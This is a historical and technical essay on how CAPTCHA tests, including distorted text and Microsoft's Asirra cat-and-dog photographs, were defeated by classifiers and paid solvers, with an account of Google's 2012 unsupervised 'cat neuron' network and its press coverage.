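The choice of 1 per cent made little difference, because the lowest score apart from the two zeros was 2 per cent. Backgrounds gave the least protection. Blizzard, a games company, put its text on scenes from its games, but the letters had to stand out enough for people to see them, and the program could use the same contrast.

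Crowding the letters together was the best defence, but only if nothing else revealed their positions. eBay's characters touched, but there were always six digits of almost the same width, so Decaptcha could estimate where to divide them. Google varied the number of characters and their width, and Decaptcha got none right. Another program might still have succeeded, since Chellapilla and Simard's had passed an earlier version of Google's test 4.9 per cent of the time.

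Some common defences did more harm to people than to programs. Using capitals, small letters and digits instead of digits alone reduced people's accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent, while the classifier's fell from 100 to 92 per cent when trained on 40 challenges instead of ten. When characters were crowded together, people's accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain overlap. In an earlier study, the two groups of paid solvers passed reCAPTCHA only about 72 and 75 per cent of the time, compared with 89 to 98 per cent for four of the other tests.

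### Google's 99.8 per cent

Google soon had a program that could read the text in its own test, reCAPTCHA. Its researchers had built the program, a convolutional network, to read street numbers in the photographs Google takes for its maps. The network took in the whole image and produced the complete number, having learned to separate and recognise the digits in a single step.

They then trained a network of this type on distorted text from reCAPTCHA. It correctly transcribed 99.8 per cent of the puzzles in the hardest category. These puzzles were computer-generated rather than words from old books, so the result doesn't mean that software could read every faded page. But distorted text could no longer separate people from programs as a security test, even if the test was repeated.

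In 2014 Google stopped using typed text as reCAPTCHA's standard test. Preece reports in *Google ditching CAPTCHA in favour of something less annoying* that most users would only have to tick a box to say they were not robots, while Google's software judged their behaviour during the visit. Distorted text remained as a fallback for doubtful cases, and some mobile phone users were given photographs to sort.

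### People who solve CAPTCHAs for money

Even a test that no program can pass does not stop someone who pays people to take it. Manber had suspected this at Yahoo in 2002, and by 2011 researchers could measure the accuracy of both an underground solving service and workers on Mechanical Turk.

The 2003 theory does not cover a program that forwards each picture to a paid worker and types in the reply, because such a program passes the test without solving any AI problem.

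The designers' target of one pass in 10,000 came from the price of this labour. Suppose one automatic attempt costs *c* and the program has a pass rate of *p*. It needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so each pass costs *c*/*p*. If a person charges *w* for a correct answer, the program is cheaper only if

*p* > *c*/*w*.

If a person costs 10,000 times as much as an automatic attempt, a program that passes less than 0.01 per cent of the time costs more per passed test than the person. Making the test even harder for programs then doesn't help the website, because the attacker hires people and pays *w*. A CAPTCHA can therefore protect only things worth less than *w* to the attacker.

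This price is low. The employees in Microsoft's experiment took 19 seconds on average to read ten characters, many of them badly distorted. At that speed a person could solve about 240 eight-character challenges an hour. Assuming a wage of one dollar an hour, each answer costs about 0.4 cents. A million worthless accounts would therefore cost about $4,200, which would be a nuisance to someone who wants that many, but 0.4 cents would not matter to someone who buys concert tickets and resells each for $20 more.

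Chellapilla and colleagues made a similar estimate for email in 2005. A test at sign-up added at most 2 cents to the cost of sending a thousand junk messages, because a spammer could send many messages from one account. The lowest estimate of what a thousand messages earned was about 2.5 cents, and many spammers earned five to ten times that. Junk mail was therefore still profitable, even though programs could not reliably read the harder tests.

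A website can raise spammers' costs, for example by requiring another challenge after every hundred messages. But honest people who send a lot of mail then have to solve more challenges too.

### Whether breaking the tests advanced text recognition

Under the 2003 theory, anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would also solve a useful AI problem. Mori and Malik's work comes closest to this. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, they point out that the same basic ideas were used to find people in pictures and to recognise handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects. They also valued the test itself, because its public code could produce practically unlimited pictures with difficult clutter when most collections of test images were small. But distorted words are flat and unshaded, so they lack much of the image variation that makes cats hard to recognise. Malik and two other colleagues had also already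 used shape contexts on digits and solid objects before he and Mori applied them to Gimpy.

Most of the other programs also used existing methods. Chellapilla and Simard took their network from document reading, where it had misread only 0.4 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard collection. They made the useful finding that reading programs were weakest at separating characters, and sketched a way for a program to learn to do this. But they had no results for that method, and used what they had learned to design harder CAPTCHAs. Bursztein and colleagues relied on simple classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour, and some of their best results came from quirks of particular websites, such as eBay always using six digits, which don't help a program read an old book.

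Google developed a network to read street numbers for its maps, and that network finally read reCAPTCHA's hardest text. This suggests that efforts to break CAPTCHAs contributed less to text recognition than they gained from it. reCAPTCHA's clearer benefit was the transcribed books, which came from the people who typed the words, not from anyone who broke the test.

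## Asirra, the test that asked users to pick out cats

By 2007 programs could read much of the distorted text that websites relied on, and researchers at Microsoft proposed a test with photographs of pets instead. They called it Asirra, for Animal Species Image Recognition for Restricting Access. The user saw twelve photographs of cats and dogs and had to select all the cats.

Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported in *Asirra* that people could solve the test 99.6 per cent of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected a program to have no better than one chance in 54,000 of solving it, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Within a year, a classifier could pass about one challenge in ten.

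In *Find the Felines*, a March 2007 report in the newspaper The Spokesman-Review, Jeremy Elson cited email services such as Hotmail as an example of sites that needed protection.

Cats and dogs were a sensible choice because people seldom confuse them but programs often did. Both animals have fur, four legs and a tail, both curl up, and the leading programs in that year's PASCAL VOC contest often ranked dogs highly when looking for cats. Users also had nothing to type, so different names for the same animal didn't matter. But with only two possible answers, a program could get about half the photographs right by chance, so a challenge needed as many as twelve.

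### Labels from animal shelters

In 2007, no program could generate new, realistic photographs of cats, and any program that could label existing ones could also have passed the test. Asirra therefore had to use photographs that people had already labelled for some other reason.

Microsoft got Asirra's photographs from Petfinder, a website that advertises homeless animals. Petfinder had more than three million photographs of cats and dogs, and nearly 10,000 new ones arrived every day. Volunteers at thousands of animal shelters in the United States and Canada had recorded the species of each animal. They had good reason to be accurate, because a family looking for a cat would never find one listed as a dog. In return for the photographs, Microsoft put an "adopt me" link under each one.

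The link leads to an advertisement that gives the animal's species, so a safe version of the test has to cancel the challenge as soon as somebody follows a link. Petfinder also showed its current advertisements to everyone, so the secret photographs were presumably those of animals that had already found homes.

Parkhi (2011), in *Classification, Detection and Segmentation of Deformable Animals in Images*, explains that Asirra left out some of the photographs shelters uploaded, including those with too few pixels, very long or narrow ones, and those of other animals. The researchers also had a way to remove confusing pictures, such as those of very young animals. If many users got the same photograph wrong but then passed another challenge, they were probably human, and the website could stop showing that photograph.

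### The case for a private collection

The 2003 theory did not allow a CAPTCHA to depend on a secret database, as Asirra did. The inventors acknowledged this but argued that it was worth the risk. Microsoft's patent *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit* divides CAPTCHAs into two classes. In Class I, which includes distorted text, the only secret is a random number that a public program turns into a puzzle. Class II adds a secret collection. The inventors conceded that Class I tests take little code, never run out of puzzles, and leave no long-term secret to guard. But most Class I tests used distorted text, and programs had come "disturbingly" close to people at reading it. Recognising photographs of the real world drew on a much wider range of human abilities, so the inventors expected a far larger gap between people and programs.

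This practical defence leaves open how hard the collection would be to copy. Suppose an attacker pays people to solve challenges and keeps the answers. If the website draws photographs at random from three million, the attacker will have seen 90 per cent of them after about 576,000 challenges. At 30 seconds each and a dollar an hour, that costs around $4,800. A program that looks up the photographs it knows and guesses the rest would then classify 95 per cent of photographs correctly and pass 54 per cent of challenges. It would also have to keep up with new photographs, about 0.3 per cent of the collection per day.

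The money would also buy accounts in the meantime, because each solved challenge opens one. A service that sold solved CAPTCHAs could collect the labels as a by-product. Blum had objected that anyone who solves enough challenges from a secret collection learns what is in it, and for Asirra this objection was therefore serious. As it turned out, nobody needed to copy more than a tiny part of the collection.

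### From one photograph to twelve

A user had to be right about all twelve photographs. If a program is right about a single photograph with probability *p*, and the website draws the photographs independently, its pass rate is

*p*<sup>12</sup>.

Someone who tosses a coin for each of the 12 photographs has a 0.5<sup>12</sup> chance of passing, or one in 4,096. The number of cats must vary for this to hold, because if every challenge contained exactly six, a guesser would have only 924 combinations to choose from.

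As accuracy on single photographs improves, the pass rate rises slowly at first and then very fast. It is 0.2 per cent at 60 per cent accuracy, 1.4 per cent at 70 per cent, and 28 per cent at 90 per cent. Near 90 per cent accuracy, each further percentage point adds almost four points to the pass rate. A classifier that seems mediocre on single photographs can therefore be a serious threat, and one that improves from good to very good can make the test ineffective.

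In an informal poll, computer vision researchers thought it would be difficult to exceed 60 per cent accuracy without a major advance, according to the description of the Asirra photographs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. A program with 60 per cent accuracy would pass one challenge in 459.

### Partial credit and the 99.6 per cent

Someone who is right about 99 photographs in 100 still fails one in nine challenges of twelve photographs, so Elson and colleagues wanted to make the test more forgiving without helping programs. The simplest change would be to accept eleven right answers out of twelve, but this would raise a guesser's chances thirteenfold, from one in 4,096 to one in 315, because there are twelve ways to make a single mistake.

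Asirra's designers proposed a rule called partial credit. A user who classifies exactly eleven of the twelve photographs correctly does not pass, but the website records the result. If the same user makes no more than one mistake on the next challenge, they pass. A user who makes two or more mistakes loses the credit and starts again.

For a user who is right about each photograph with probability *p*, three numbers describe the rule:

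- α = *p*<sup>12</sup>, the chance of a perfect answer
- β = 12 × *p*<sup>11</sup> × (1 − *p*), the chance of exactly one mistake
- γ = α + β, the chance of passing with credit in hand

The average number of challenges before the website accepts the user is

(1 + β) / (α + βγ).

For a guesser this comes to 3,957, barely less than the 4,096 without partial credit, because a guesser hardly ever has two near misses in a row. People often do, so in the inventors' experiments the rule reduced the share of people who had not passed within two challenges from 2.8 to 0.4 per cent.

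Given the second figure, the 99.6 per cent in the paper's summary is evidently the share of people who passed within two challenges under the partial-credit rule. The share who passed a single challenge outright was much lower. If 2.8 per cent of people failed two ordinary challenges in a row, and the two attempts were independent, about 17 per cent failed each one and 83 per cent passed. That pass rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 98.5 per cent per photograph. With this accuracy, 0.4 per cent of people would fail to pass within two challenges under the partial-credit rule, which matches what the inventors found.

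So one user in six failed the first challenge. This was still a good result compared with distorted text, but a website that did not give partial credit could not expect a 99.6 per cent pass rate.

### The token bucket and the one in 54,000

The figure for programs, one in 54,000, is about thirteen times worse than a program would do by guessing. It makes sense only with a second rule, which Microsoft's researchers called a token bucket, after a method for limiting traffic on computer networks.

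*Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* (Douceur, Elson and Howell, 2009), a patent application, describes a rule to limit random guessing. Each user starts with a few tokens in a "bucket" and loses them through wrong answers. Once the bucket is empty, the website treats even a correct answer as wrong, so the user needs two correct answers to get in. If the first earns three tokens, for example, the second has to come within the next three attempts.

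Someone who usually answers correctly will hardly notice the token system. A guesser who has run out of tokens has to guess correctly, a 1-in-4,096 chance, and then do it again almost immediately. With three tokens per correct answer, this happens about once in 5.6 million attempts.

The published figure seems to combine this rule with partial credit and a classifier of 60 per cent accuracy, the limit that the experts in the poll had in mind. With partial credit, such a classifier passes one challenge in 404. If the website then ignores a correct answer unless one of the previous three attempts was also correct, the result is

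1/404 × 3/404 ≈ 1/54,400.

The three tokens are an assumption, but a match this close is unlikely to be chance. The wording also fits, since both the paper and the poll include an exception for a "major advance".

On this reading, the figure depended on programs staying at 60 per cent accuracy. Without the two rules, the same classifier would pass one challenge in 459, so the rules accounted for most of the apparent security. The bucket also works only if the website can tell that several attempts come from the same user. An attacker who controls thousands of hijacked computers can make a few attempts from each without emptying any bucket.

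### Golle's classifier

The cryptographer Philippe Golle soon showed that a computer could do far better than 60 per cent. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008), first released in March of that year, described a classifier that classified 82.7 per cent of the photographs correctly. It would pass a twelve-photograph challenge 10.3 per cent of the time.

Golle worked with about 13,000 labelled photographs from Asirra, or 0.4 per cent of the collection. Labelling that many by hand is tedious but manageable. It would take about nine hours at the speed of the people in Microsoft's study.

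The classifier reduced each photograph to two kinds of hand-designed features, one for colour and one for texture. For colour, the program laid a grid over the picture and checked whether each cell contained any pixels of each colour. It used three grids. The first had a single cell covering the whole picture and 1,000 colours, the second had nine cells and 640 colours, and the third had 25 cells and 360 colours. Together they produced 15,760 yes-or-no values. The program did not count pixels, so a cell with one orange pixel got the same value for orange as a cell full of them.

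To measure texture, the program collected thousands of five-by-five-pixel tiles from the photographs, leaving out any that closely resembled ones it already had. It then found the patch in each photograph that best matched each tile and recorded how close the match was. A tile with alternating light and dark lines would match a tabby closely and a black Labrador poorly.

The program passed these features to support-vector machines, a common type of classifier at the time. Such a machine compares a new photograph with stored examples from the training set. For the colour features, one way to measure the similarity of two photographs is

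*K* = e<sup>−0.001 *d*</sup>,

where *d* is the number of yes-or-no answers on which they differ. Two photographs that differ on 500 answers have a similarity of 0.61, and two that differ on 2,000 have a similarity of 0.14. The machine adds up the similarities to stored cats and subtracts the similarities to stored dogs, each multiplied by a weight, and answers "cat" if the total is above a threshold.

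Training chooses the weights so that the boundary between the two categories is as far as possible from the examples on either side. Most examples get a weight of zero. The others, called support vectors, lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. One dog on a familiar sofa is therefore less likely to mislead this classifier than to mislead a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Golle trained one classifier on colour and another on texture, then combined their outputs. He got his best result by training on 8,000 photographs and testing on 2,000 others. He ran all of this on an ordinary PC.

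Colour was surprisingly useful for identifying the cats. Programmers who later repeated the colour part of the experiment with 10,000 photographs were right 77 per cent of the time from colours alone, which would pass about 4 per cent of challenges. Bursztein and colleagues later considered a text test broken if a program could pass 1 per cent of its challenges, and by that standard colour alone was enough to break Asirra.

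### Cats, coats and carpets

None of Golle's features describes an ear, a muzzle or the outline of an animal. The classifier may have learned which coats are typical of cats and which of dogs, or it may have learned where people photograph each animal. If shelters tend to photograph dogs outside on grass and cats indoors on blankets, a green patch in a bottom corner would suggest a dog, and the colour grid would detect it.

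Later work at Oxford University suggests that locating the animal in a photograph improved accuracy. In *Cats and Dogs* (2012), Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues trained classifiers on a different collection of pet photographs. Using visual words from the whole picture, without any information about where the animal was, they got 82.6 per cent right, almost exactly Golle's figure. When the program also located the head and counted the visual words there separately, accuracy rose to 85.1 per cent. Separating the body from the background raised it to 87.8 per cent.

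Fur was therefore informative, and more so when the program had information about where to find it. The background may still have contributed to the first result, or to Golle's. Golle also trained and tested on photographs from the same source, so any habits of shelter photographers would have appeared in both sets. Pinto and colleagues had warned about such scores that same year, after their crude model did well on Caltech-101.

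For a website, an account opened by a program that recognises carpets is as much of a nuisance as one opened by a program that recognises cats. The difference matters for the win-win argument of 2003 that AI would progress whenever somebody broke a CAPTCHA. Golle's program could only separate Petfinder's cats from its dogs, and it did so moderately well. It would also have labelled a photograph of a fox or an empty sofa as a cat or a dog.

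Keeping the collection secret did not protect Asirra against the classifier, which worked on photographs it had never seen. An attacker needed only enough examples to train it, and each test supplied twelve. Microsoft also released 30,000 labelled photographs to encourage researchers to try to break Asirra, so later attackers did not have to spend the nine hours.

### Two safeguards, two verdicts

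At the end of his paper's first version, Golle thought that Asirra could still offer "an appealing balance between usability and security" if websites used the right safeguards. In the final version, published that October, he examined the inventors' two scoring rules. He recommended the token bucket and advised against partial credit, which he said weakened Asirra "considerably".

The formulas above show why. The table gives the long-run share of challenges that end in acceptance. The last column assumes that a correct answer earns three tokens and that the user has already emptied the first bucket.

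| User | Accuracy per photograph | No extra rule | Partial credit | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 3,957 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Classifier at the experts' limit | 60% | 1 in 459 | 1 in 404 | 1 in 70,500 |
| Golle's classifier | 82.7% | 10.2% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| People | about 98.5% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 82.9% |

The inventors had tested partial credit against a guesser, who gains almost nothing from it. But Golle's classifier makes exactly one mistake in about a quarter of all challenges, more than twice as often as it makes none, so giving partial credit for a single mistake raises its pass rate by half.

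The token bucket reduces the classifier's pass rate to less than a third of what it was and has almost no effect on people. It works because people's correct answers come close together, while a program's are scattered among failures. The classifier still passes 2.8 per cent of the time, or about once in 35 attempts, and that rate applies only to an attacker who keeps trying from the same computer. With 10,000 hijacked computers, each starting with three tokens, the classifier would pass the test on about 2,770 of them before any ran out of tokens.

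A website could also have shown more photographs. With 24 instead of 12, Golle's classifier would pass 1 per cent of the time, but people would pass only 69 per cent of the time and would need twice as long. Allowing a few mistakes would have worked better. With 40 photographs and up to three mistakes allowed, people would pass more than 99 per cent of the time and the classifier about 7 per cent, but each challenge would take people well over a minute.

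All these remedies depended on people staying well ahead of programs on each photograph. In 2008 they were 16 percentage points ahead.

### The Oxford face detectors

The Oxford researchers cut that lead by more than half. They started from a weakness of the deformable part model, which works poorly on a cat's body. But the head keeps its shape when the cat curls up.

In *The Truth About Cats and Dogs* (2011), Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues described a program that found whole animals by starting with the head. It detected the head with a part model, took the fur colour from it, and marked the area of similar colour as the body. In Parkhi's thesis, this method raised the average precision for cats on one set of test photographs from 29 to 48 per cent.

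The program needed even less information to tell cats from dogs. It ran one detector trained on cats' faces and another trained on dogs' faces over the whole photograph, and kept the highest score from each. A simple classifier then compared the two scores, without needing details of coat colour, body shape or background.

To train these detectors, the researchers collected 7,349 photographs of 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds, mostly from websites where owners share pictures of their pets. They marked the head in each photograph used for training. They removed pictures that were poorly lit or that showed a pet far from the centre or wearing clothes.

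The face detectors classified 94.2 per cent of the test photographs from this collection correctly. Without any further training, they classified 92.9 per cent of 24,990 public Asirra photographs from Microsoft correctly. Parkhi and colleagues estimated that this accuracy would pass 42 per cent of Asirra challenges, compared with 9.2 per cent for Golle's method. They had apparently rounded Golle's accuracy down to 82 per cent before converting it.

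The small drop between the two collections is the best sign that this program recognised something about the animals. It was trained on owners' snapshots and still worked on shelter photographs, so it could not have depended on the habits of shelter photographers. It also came closer to what the 2003 theory had predicted. The same face detectors, together with visual words for the fur, could identify the right breed out of 37 more than half the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for random guessing.

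This was a more serious problem for Asirra than Golle's result, because the token bucket no longer helped much. At a pass rate of 41 per cent, correct answers come so often that the bucket is seldom empty. Under the rule in the table, the program would still get in on 33 per cent of its attempts.

Websites went on using the test anyway. In April 2012, the technology writer Ed Bott discovered Asirra and recommended it in *Finally a captcha that works for humans* (Bott, 2012). He complained, justifiably, that he often had to refresh distorted text three or four times before he could read it. But Parkhi's thesis, submitted the year before, already included a section called "Cracking Asirra".

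### The Kaggle contest and the end of the service

*Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (Lopez, 2013) reports that Kaggle, a website that runs programming contests, held a competition in the autumn of 2013 to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Entrants received 25,000 labelled photographs from Asirra for training, according to PyImageSearch's *k-NN classifier for image classification* (2016). This was about three times as many as Golle had used for his best result.

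The winner, Pierre Sermanet, used a convolutional network that correctly classified 98.9 per cent of the test photographs. At that accuracy, it would pass Asirra's test 88 per cent of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy per photograph | Pass rate for twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Golle, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Oxford, 2011–12 | 92.9% | 41% |
| Kaggle winner, 2014 | 98.9% | 88% |

People in Microsoft's own study classified about 98.5 per cent of photographs correctly and passed about 83 per cent of single challenges, which is no better than a program that passes seven times out of eight. The comparison is rough, because the human figure is inferred from the share of people who failed twice, some of whom were probably careless. Removing every confusing photograph might have brought people close to 100 per cent, but the program would still have passed often enough to make the test pointless.

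Microsoft closed Asirra on 6 October 2014. A notice on websites that used it asked visitors to tell the site's administrator to switch to a different CAPTCHA, and gave no reason for the closure. Gluster, an open-source project, used Asirra to screen new accounts on its wiki, and somebody there noticed the warning the same day. Clift (2014) replied in *gluster wiki*, a message to the project's mailing list, that they had "better figure out a replacement pronto".

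## Google's 2012 network that responded to cats

The programs that defeated Asirra had all learned from photographs that people had labelled, which takes a lot of time. In 2012, researchers from Google and Stanford University presented a network trained on unlabelled pictures. One of its units, which became known as the "cat neuron", responded more strongly to cats' faces than to most other pictures.

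The researchers needed labelled pictures to find this unit after training, although newspapers reported that the machine had taught itself to recognise cats. The unit classified only 74.8 per cent of the test pictures correctly, while a program that always answered "no cat" would have scored 64.8 per cent.

### Learning features without labels

Unsupervised feature learning means training a network to find useful features in unlabelled data. Most earlier networks trained this way had learned only simple features, such as edges and blobs. One had learned to detect faces, but people had done part of the work by training it only on faces that were already aligned. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, suspected that the earlier networks and their training sets had been too small.

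The researchers took one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of ten million YouTube videos. Earlier work typically used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. To estimate how common faces were, the researchers ran an existing face detector on 100,000 small patches from the frames. It detected a face in less than 3 per cent of the patches.

The network was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It converts a picture into feature values, rebuilds the picture from those values, and compares the result with the original. The original is the right answer, so nobody has to supply a label. Copying every pixel would be a perfect but useless solution, so training also penalises the network for using many features at once.

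### Filters, pooling and contrast

The network had nine layers, in three stages of three layers each. The first stage works as follows.

1. Each unit in the filter layer calculates a weighted sum of the pixels in a square of 18 by 18. In three colours, this takes 972 weights. Eight different filters cover each position.
2. Each pooling unit takes the filter outputs from a neighbourhood of 5 by 5, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. Outputs of 3 and 4 give 5. If a stripe moves slightly and the outputs become 4 and 3, the result is still 5.
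3. The contrast layer subtracts the local average from each value and divides by the typical size of what is left. Two neighbouring values of 6 and 2 have an average of 4, which leaves 2 and −2, and dividing by 2 gives 1 and −1. If the light drops by half, the values become 3 and 1, but the result is the same.

The second stage treats this output as a new picture with eight colours instead of three, and the third stage does the same with the second stage's output. Training changes only the filters, since the pooling and contrast steps follow fixed rules.

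The network's filters had separate weights at every position, so it was not convolutional. Eight shared filters would have needed only 7,776 weights in the first layer. Without sharing, the whole network had about a billion weights, roughly 100 times as many as other large networks of the time. Le and colleagues chose this design because a network with separate weights can learn to tolerate changes besides shifts, but a filter learned in one corner of the picture does not help in another.

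For each picture *x*, the first stage tries to make the following total as small as possible:

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + λ(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Here *x*′ is the rebuilt picture, so the first part is the sum of the squared errors over all the pixel values. The second part, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the sum of the outputs *p* of the *k* pooling units. The researchers set λ to 0.1.

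Two filters that respond with 3 and 4 add 5 to the sum if they belong to the same pool, and 7 if they belong to separate pools. Training therefore tends to make the filters in a pool respond to similar things, such as the same edge in slightly different places. It also tends to produce a few strong responses rather than many weak ones. One pool with an output of 5 adds 5 to the sum, while 25 pools with an output of 1 each add 25 in total, although the squares of the outputs add up to 25 in both cases.

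The later stages have the same goal, except that each rebuilds the output of the stage below. Training minimises the sum of all three totals, and nothing in that sum depends on whether a picture contains a cat. A unit for cats' faces can still develop, probably because these faces share a pattern that appears often on YouTube, and describing it with one strong response adds little to the sum.

### Three days on 1,000 machines

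The network was too large for one machine, so the researchers split it across 169 machines, each handling one area of the picture. They ran five copies of this arrangement, each on a fifth of the pictures. Each copy fetched the current weights from central servers, calculated corrections from 100 pictures and sent them back without waiting for the other copies, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, the software that managed this.

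Training took three days on 1,000 machines, each with 16 processor cores. The total was

16,000 cores × 72 hours = 1,152,000 core-hours.

A single core would have needed more than 130 years, or almost seven minutes per picture. The slides for the conference talk, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le, 2012), give the training time as a week, which would raise the total to about 2.7 million core-hours.

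### How the researchers found the cat neuron

The trained network had no output for "cat" or any other named category. The researchers had to test its units on labelled pictures to find out whether any of them responded to a particular kind of object.

They first tested for faces, using 37,000 pictures. Of these, 13,026 showed faces and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection that people had sorted into categories. They resized the pictures to fit the area that a unit in the top layer covers. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest output, counted every picture above the threshold as a face, and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. They then picked the unit with the highest accuracy.

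They repeated this for cats, which are common on YouTube. They took the 10,000 cat pictures from the collection Zhang, Sun and Tang made for their 2008 cat head detector, and another 18,409 pictures from ImageNet. The table shows the share of test pictures classified correctly.

| Method | Faces | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
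| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 YouTube patches, used as a template | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best unit without the contrast layers | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% | 74.8% |

Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test pictures inflates the result. But the untrained network had the same advantage and reached only 66.0 per cent for cats, so that choice probably explains little of the improvement.

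Even so, the cat neuron was a poor classifier. A program that always answered "no" would have missed all 10,000 cats, and the neuron made only about 28% fewer mistakes than that. Its accuracy implies that its correct detections outnumbered its false alarms by about 2,840. For example, it might have found 5,000 cats with about 2,160 false alarms, or 3,500 cats with about 660.

The test was also easier than Asirra. Most of the cats faced the camera, and the other pictures were a random selection, whereas in Asirra every picture that wasn't a cat was a dog. Golle's classifier had still got 82.7 per cent of Asirra's photographs right on an ordinary PC.

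The evidence for faces was stronger. When Le and colleagues removed every training picture in which the existing detector found a face and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent. That was slightly below the template's accuracy, so the original unit must have depended on the faces in the training set.

The researchers also tested how well the face unit coped with image variation. They shifted ten pictures of faces by up to 20 pixels, resized them to between 0.4 and 1.6 times their original size, and used ten series of pictures in which a head turned by up to 90 degrees. They reported that the unit tolerated these changes well. Pinto and colleagues had recommended this kind of controlled test, but ten faces are a small sample, and the researchers reported no such test for the cat neuron.

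### The picture of the neuron's preferred input

The project became famous for a blurred picture of a cat's face. The researchers calculated this picture rather than taking it from a YouTube video or averaging many pictures of cats. Their method was similar to training, except that it adjusted the picture's pixels instead of the network's weights.

For each pixel, the program calculates whether a higher or lower value would increase the unit's output, and changes the pixel slightly in that direction. It then rescales the whole picture so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1, and repeats these steps until the output stops rising. If *f*(*x*) is the unit's output for the picture *x*, the program is looking for the *x* that

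maximises *f*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = 1.

The rescaling keeps the program from increasing the output just by making all the values larger. The program may still stop at a picture that produces a higher output than any similar picture but not the highest possible. The researchers therefore also looked at the test pictures that produced the strongest responses, and showed the top 48 for the face unit.

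Neither method shows what else the unit responds to. A unit that responds most strongly to one cat's face may respond almost as strongly to a dog's face or a cushion, and only weakly to most other cats.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues found this problem in later networks trained with labels. Other researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 pictures it responded to most strongly showed the same kind of object. But the categories averaged about 700 pictures each, so a unit could count as a lamp detector and still miss most of the lamps. Gale and colleagues counted hits and false alarms over all the pictures and found that even the most selective units missed many objects of their category, gave many false alarms, or both. They did not test Google's network, but the cat neuron's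 modest accuracy fits the pattern.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single units were special. They took random combinations of a layer's units and looked for the pictures that produced the highest combined output. These pictures had as much in common as those that produced the highest output from a single unit. On this view, information about cats would be spread over a whole layer, and one unit would capture only part of it. They ran this experiment on networks for handwritten digits and labelled photographs, so it is only indirect evidence about the cat neuron.

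Szegedy and colleagues used Google's network in a second experiment. They trained a classifier for cars on the features from the network's last layer, then calculated tiny changes to pictures of cars that the classifier had recognised. People could hardly see the changes, but the classifier no longer recognised the cars. Features that still work when a head is turned can therefore fail when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels.

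### Training with labels on 22,000 categories

In a second stage, the researchers trained a network to name the objects in ImageNet, this time with labels. They started with a network that had already learned features from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures, and added one classifier for each category on top of it. They trained these classifiers first and then adjusted the weights of the entire network.

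The researchers used two versions of ImageNet, the larger of which had about 14 million pictures in 22,000 categories. They trained on half of the pictures and tested on the other half. As a control, they also trained a network that started with random weights and learned only from the labelled pictures.

| Method | Accuracy, 10,000 categories | Accuracy, 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
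| Labelled pictures only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Unlabelled pictures first, then labelled ones | 19.2% | 15.8% |

In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) reported a "70 percent relative improvement in accuracy" without giving the accuracy itself. The figure is correct, since accuracy rose from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent, but the network still got about five pictures out of six wrong.

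A random guess at this task would be right less than 0.005 per cent of the time, and many of the categories are hard for people too. The slides list several similar sharks, including the smoothhound and the Florida smoothhound, as separate categories.

The unlabelled pictures accounted for less than half of the 70 per cent improvement. Trained only on labelled pictures, the network already beat the earlier record by 4.3 percentage points, and training on unlabelled pictures first added another 2.2. The unlabelled pictures mattered more on the smaller version of ImageNet, where they added 3.1 points and the network would have fallen slightly short of the record without them. The comparisons with earlier work are approximate because the researchers divided the pictures differently.

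### What the newspapers reported

Markoff (2012) wrote in the New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* that the network had "taught itself to recognize cats". The Los Angeles Times article *Google's artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* said that a computer shown millions of YouTube videos would come up with the concept of a cat on its own. Jeff Dean, who led the project with Andrew Ng, encouraged this reading when he told Markoff, "It basically invented the concept of a cat."

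The network was trained to rebuild pictures, without labels showing which ones contained cats, and it could not classify a picture as containing a cat or not. The researchers decided to look for cats, supplied 10,000 labelled cat pictures, and chose the unit and its threshold. Anyone who wanted a working cat recogniser would still have needed labelled pictures, and could have trained a better classifier on them directly. The second-stage network could name objects because it had been trained on labels.

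Press coverage also got some details wrong. The network trained on single video frames, not whole videos. The "16,000 computers" in the title of Smithsonian's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* were processor cores, spread across 1,000 computers. Markoff also overstated the network's improvement on ImageNet when he wrote that it had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier programs, since accuracy rose from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent.

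His article did quote Ng, who called his own comparison between the network's weights and the connections in a brain "loose and frankly awful". The researchers estimated that the human visual cortex has a million times as many neurons and connections as their network.

### The case for its importance

The result was scientifically interesting mainly because a unit that responded to faces had developed in a network trained on mixed, unlabelled pictures. Some neurons in the brain also respond mainly to faces, and scientists did not know whether these neurons needed some kind of teaching to develop. Le and colleagues concluded that a baby could, at least in principle, learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them. But a network trained on ten million still pictures is not good evidence of how babies actually learn.

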